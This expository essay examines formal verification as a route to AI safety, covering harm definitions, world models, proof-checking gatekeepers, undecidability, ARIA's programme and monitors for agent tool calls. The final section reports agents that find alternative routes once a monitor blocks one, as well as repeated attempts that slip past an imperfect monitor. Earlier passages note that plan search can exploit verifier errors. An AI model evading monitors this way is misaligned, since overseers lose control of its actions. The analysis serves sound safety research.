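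Counting bad outcomes is not enough to define safety. Suppose that 100 patients have a disease that would kill 50 of them if untreated. Drug A has no side effects and saves 30 of those 50. Drug B cures the disease in everyone but causes a fatal allergic reaction in 20 patients. With either drug 80 patients survive, but 10 of the people killed by drug B would have recovered without treatment.

In 2022 Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson proposed a definition that captures the difference. It compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action. If U measures how well a person fares, a is the action taken and d is the default, then in simplified form

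harm = max(0, U(outcome of d) − U(outcome of a))

Let U be 1 for a patient who survives and 0 for one who dies, and let the default be no treatment. Drug A then does no harm, and drug B does 10 units of harm.

The formula goes wrong when a second cause would have done the same damage. Say an AI system opens a valve and floods a cellar, which costs the owner £10,000. If it had left the valve shut, a second AI system would have opened another valve a minute later and caused the same flood. The owner loses £10,000 either way, so

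harm = max(0, −10,000 − (−10,000)) = 0

The second system also did no harm, because it never acted. Both systems satisfy the specification "do no harm", even though the cellar is flooded.

In the same year, Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern published a definition of harm that handles such cases. It builds on a formal theory of causation in which a test for whether one event caused another can hold fixed other things that actually happened. Here, the second valve stayed shut. With that held fixed, the cellar would have remained dry if the first valve had stayed shut too, so opening the first valve caused the flood. Roughly, an action is harmful if it causes an outcome that leaves someone below a default level of well-being, and the alternative would have been better for that person.

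Both definitions need a default, which somebody has to choose. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, gives the example of limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Doing nothing could be a suitable default for a new grid controller. But if an AI system runs a hospital ventilator, doing nothing would kill the patient, so a system that supplied too little oxygen and left the patient with brain damage would do no harm according to the first definition.

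Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. They also warn that a measurable proxy for harm could diverge from actual harm once a capable system optimises for it, as proxies often do. They suggest making specifications stricter than necessary, for instance by forbidding any influence on some part of the world. Engineers can also specify a whole system, such as a car, when they can't specify a component, such as its vision system. A proof can also cover several candidate specifications at once.

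They add that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should aim for. That is fair, but an error in the statement does more damage to a method meant to provide a guarantee than to one with a weaker aim. Requiring "no blackout" rules out much of what people fear from a power grid, but no formula comes close to doing the same for an assistant that answers any question from anyone. A definition of harm to one person also doesn't settle how to weigh harms to different people.

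### Building the world model

The harm definitions also make the world model harder to build. The two drugs lead to the same number of deaths, so a model that only predicts outcomes can't distinguish them. The world model has to describe what would have happened to each patient under the other drug.

All models of the world contain errors, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to reflect them. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

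(1 − ε)ⁿ

A grid controller that acts once a minute takes 525,600 steps a year. To keep this probability at 99%, ε can be no more than about one in 50 million. The formula is sound, but someone has to justify the value of ε, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that people should assume conditions will change, because powerful AI will help change them.

People are especially hard to model. The proposal is for the model to list the things each person might do and for the proof to cover all of them. This avoids false precision, but it can rule out every useful system, as it does for self-driving cars in city traffic. The same problem arises for a system that answers chemistry questions, because somebody could misuse almost any answer. If the model includes that possibility, the verifier has to reject nearly every answer, and if it doesn't, the guarantee doesn't cover misuse.

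Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. This helps with assumptions that somebody has written down, but not with omissions like the one behind the attack on Wi-Fi's four-way handshake.

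Their other reply is that an AI system can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require the world to be predictable enough to model. The argument has some force, but planning is easier than proving safety. A planner can stick to the parts of the world it predicts well and change course when a prediction fails. A safety proof has to cover everything the system might do, including actions whose effects nobody predicts well.

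Machines that make DNA to order show how much depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is a rule about strings of letters. The machine compares each order with a list and refuses any match, so the proof needs no model of the human body. Critics who say that such a machine would require a simulation of human biology are objecting to a stronger proposal.

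Dalrymple and colleagues also describe the stronger specification, in which an AI agent verifies that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a limit. This requires a model of how molecular structure causes disease. Hatfield-Dodds says a similar idea from Tegmark and Omohundro would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The figure is rhetorical, and AI may shorten the wait, but the two specifications differ greatly. A list of known pathogens won't stop a new one, or harmless-looking fragments that a customer joins together later.

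The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), suggested that a proof about a real AI system might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. This risk seems minor because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, current theories appear to be completely accurate in some domains, and a specification can require the system to stay within those domains. A more serious limitation is that physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous. That also depends on the state of human cells, which people have to measure.

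### Finding the proof

Hatfield-Dodds said in October 2024 that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition was many times smaller than that.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that people could require even an inscrutable AI system to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. A small, trusted program would check the proof, much as Lean's kernel does, and block the action if the check failed. People wouldn't need to trust the network or prove anything about it, only about the action, such as a plan for tomorrow's power stations, which is much simpler than the network that wrote it.

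In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI systems to take over much of the expert work of writing proofs, and the AI-written proofs of 2026 largely confirm this. But those proofs are about software, where a model of the processor describes nearly everything that affects a program. Proofs about physical surroundings have not advanced as far. The certificates for neural controllers in the previous section covered systems whose state can be described with a handful of numbers, while describing the state of a national grid takes many thousands.

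Another option is to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that people can verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this in its research agenda, along with world models that "remain challenging to construct". It illustrates the limits of extraction with the example of a physicist who can usually program a method they have discovered for steering a rocket, but can't program the image processing they use to recognise their own mother.

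### What undecidability rules out

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. This doesn't imply that nobody can prove an AI system safe, though people sometimes conclude that it does. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) works out what the proof does imply.

An AI system submits programs to a gatekeeper, which reads each one and decides whether it may run. The only rule is that a program must never "open the safe", which stands for any forbidden operation. The gatekeeper may take as long as it likes, but it needs machine-checkable evidence that a program obeys this rule. One program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it reaches one that is not the sum of two primes. This program obeys the rule exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, a famous claim in number theory, is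 true, so the gatekeeper can't approve it without proving the conjecture.

Goldbach's conjecture can be replaced by any other computation, using a program that runs the computation and opens the safe if it ever stops. This program is safe exactly when the computation never stops, so a gatekeeper that eventually approved every safe program, and no unsafe one, could recognise every computation that never stops. Turing's result implies that this is impossible. Unsafe programs are easier to recognise, because the gatekeeper can run each one and wait for the safe to open.

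Pérez-Acle also shows how to write a safe program that a particular gatekeeper will fail to approve. The program searches for evidence that would make the gatekeeper approve it, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the gatekeeper never approves unsafe programs, it can't approve this one, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's own code.

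A time limit makes the question decidable. If programs may run for at most T steps, the gatekeeper can run each one for T steps and observe whether it behaves safely. But a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict, so any gatekeeper that is always right must spend roughly T steps on some programs.

These results apply to a gatekeeper that has to approve every safe program. If P is the set of safe programs and O the set that the gatekeeper is obliged to approve, it needs only a set A of approved programs with

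O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A gatekeeper can run only the programs it can verify and reject everything else, including some safe programs. The Linux kernel does this with small extension programs. Engineers can also write programs with verification in mind, as the seL4 team did when it restricted where the kernel handles interrupts. An adversary can write programs that the gatekeeper can't verify, but the gatekeeper won't run them, so undecidability makes the system less useful without making it less safe.

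The drawback may often be small. Pérez-Acle tried 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and a test run of 128 steps or more caught every violation. This suggests that hard cases are rare unless somebody looks for them, but random programs are a poor guide to what a capable AI system would submit, especially one trying to get past the gatekeeper.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a further limit. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x, so a long random string has high complexity. Let P(x) here mean that x, a record of an AI system's input and output, complies with a policy. Hasan proves that a fixed formal system cannot prove statements of the form

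P(x) ∧ K(x) > n

once n is large enough. He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records above any given complexity.

That conclusion doesn't follow. The statement is unprovable because of its second half, since a formal system can't prove K(x) > n for large n, a result known since the 1970s. The first half may still be easy to prove. Suppose the policy is that the record, read as a number, must be even. About half of all records comply, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant records are plentiful. A verifier can certify each of them from its last digit, however long and random the rest is. Hasan's remedy, a proof attached to each record, also conflicts with the conclusion, because a fixed verifier would have to accept those proofs.

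### From the certificate to the deployed system

A buyer needs to know that the machine they received is the one its certificate describes. Someone could have changed a chip or installed different software. A chatbot's user sees only text sent over the internet and can't tell which system produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that certificates will let rival companies or countries trust one another's systems, and compare this with nuclear treaties whose parties can check each other's compliance. Such treaties rely on inspections, and a proof about an AI system would probably need them too. Ammann lists as an open problem how to give people who did not produce a proof good reason to believe that it is about the system in question.

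Tegmark and Omohundro's answer, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, starts with hardware. Engineers would use models of the physics to prove that simple parts such as sensors and memory meet their specifications, then combine them into larger verified systems. A sensor could be designed to erase its secret keys when somebody tampers with it, so that it could no longer pass as genuine. These parts have narrow specifications, so verifying them is more realistic than verifying a general AI system. They would also be useful on their own, for instance to restrict a chip to one location or make it stop working after a set date.

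The world model may also stop matching the world after deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring for signs of this and switching to a backup system. A car's backup has to bring the car to a safe place before the controller can be turned off, so it needs its own proof, with weaker assumptions about the road. They also propose limiting how long a certificate lasts, so that the system must be verified again before it continues. A shorter period makes the proof easier and gives errors less time to accumulate, but it doesn't help with actions whose damage appears only after the period ends, unless the specification covers later effects.

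If a capable AI system searches through many plans for one that scores well and passes the verifier, it may find plans that pass only because the verifier's model is wrong. An error that would rarely matter in ordinary use can then determine which plan the system proposes. A guarantee that allows for random model errors, such as (1 − ε)ⁿ, needs a value of ε that holds for the plans this search selects, and past data on ordinary plans can't establish that value.

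A gate restrains only the systems behind it. If one developer releases a powerful system without a verifier, proofs about other AI systems give no protection from it, although verified power stations and hospitals would be harder for it to attack.

### Would people use it?

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit, verified software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks that a system restricted to giving advice won't stay restricted, because a user can repeatedly ask it for the best next action, written as robot commands, and execute each answer. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most of the work comes at the start. Once people have good specifications and verification methods, each new system should take much less work to check, whereas thorough testing has to start over each time. Their argument is plausible for a series of grid controllers,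 but less so for general systems that keep acquiring new uses.

The largest attempt to find out whether a general AI system can be proved safe has changed course. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the proposal. According to Ammann, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifying gatekeepers.

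ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same abilities soon, according to an interview it published in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025). The programme moved the £18 million for that work to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It then cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications such as energy grids.

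As of early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a £59 million programme that now focuses on those tools and on cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who remains an adviser, as director. The programme should finish at the end of 2027.

ARIA says that AI advanced faster than expected, and that events had refuted its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. It doesn't say that proofs about physical systems failed. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The change is therefore evidence mainly about the last premise, since people adopted powerful general systems without waiting for guarantees. The change also means that the programme will test the premises about harm and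 world models less than it had planned, because software has some of the most natural specifications. Ammann still hopes to reach power grids and medical devices later, and notes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions that people have to audit.

### Rules for an agent's plans

A more modest aim is to prove that an AI agent follows particular rules when it acts. An *agent* here is a language model that works through a task by making *tool calls*, which are requests to run a program, such as one that sends an email or issues a refund. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rank ways of making AI more secure. The experts ranked formal verification of security properties, such as never sending data out without permission, ninth in importance. The paper discloses that one co-author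 helped found a company that sells monitoring tools for agents and could benefit from that ranking.

The rules can be quite simple. If an agent must log in before it reads customer data, the formula is

¬read W login

which forbids any read before the first login. A plan is a finite list of actions π = (a₁, …, aₙ), so a program can check π ⊨ φ by going through the list. Even "the agent eventually logs out" becomes checkable, because the list ends. The halting problem doesn't arise either, unless one of the actions is to run a program that the agent has written.

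*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026; updated August 2026) surveys 38 studies of such methods and finds no system that gives formal safety guarantees for whole tasks.

On one benchmark, language models had to translate English descriptions into PDDL, a language that states when each action is possible and what it changes. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning, although translations of this kind usually have valid syntax. Newer models probably do better, but the type of error is familiar. Take the rule "a refund above £100 needs a manager's approval". A faulty translation might require only that some approval appears earlier in the log. The monitor would enforce this rule perfectly, so one approval in January would permit every refund for the rest of the year.

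Dantas and colleagues consider monitoring a system during its task to be the most mature way to enforce rules. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65%. However, its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. A monitor that checks each email separately may not detect that ten harmless emails together reveal a secret.

The most striking result comes from a study of agents that handle transactions for customers. It measured the *safe success rate*, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule:

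tasks completed correctly with π ⊨ φ / all tasks

The monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one unsafe route, the agents found another. For example, an agent that can't issue a refund without checking the customer's identity might offer store credit instead.

Persistence also defeats a monitor that is only mostly reliable. If each unsafe attempt has an independent 94% chance of being blocked, an agent that makes ten attempts gets at least one through with probability

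1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46

A complete set of rules and a perfect monitor would stop all ten, but the customer would still have no refund. Blocking an action doesn't give the agent a safe way to finish the task, so somebody has to make sure one exists and the agent can find it.

These figures are provisional. The result about safe success comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty because each of those seven rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. One reviewer did the survey's initial screening, although three others later repeated it and largely agreed.

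Rules for tool calls can also restrict only what their vocabulary can express. A monitor can check "Never email anyone outside the company" by reading the recipient's address. But "Never send a misleading email" depends on what the reader will come to believe, which engineers again can't specify without a world model and a definition of harm.
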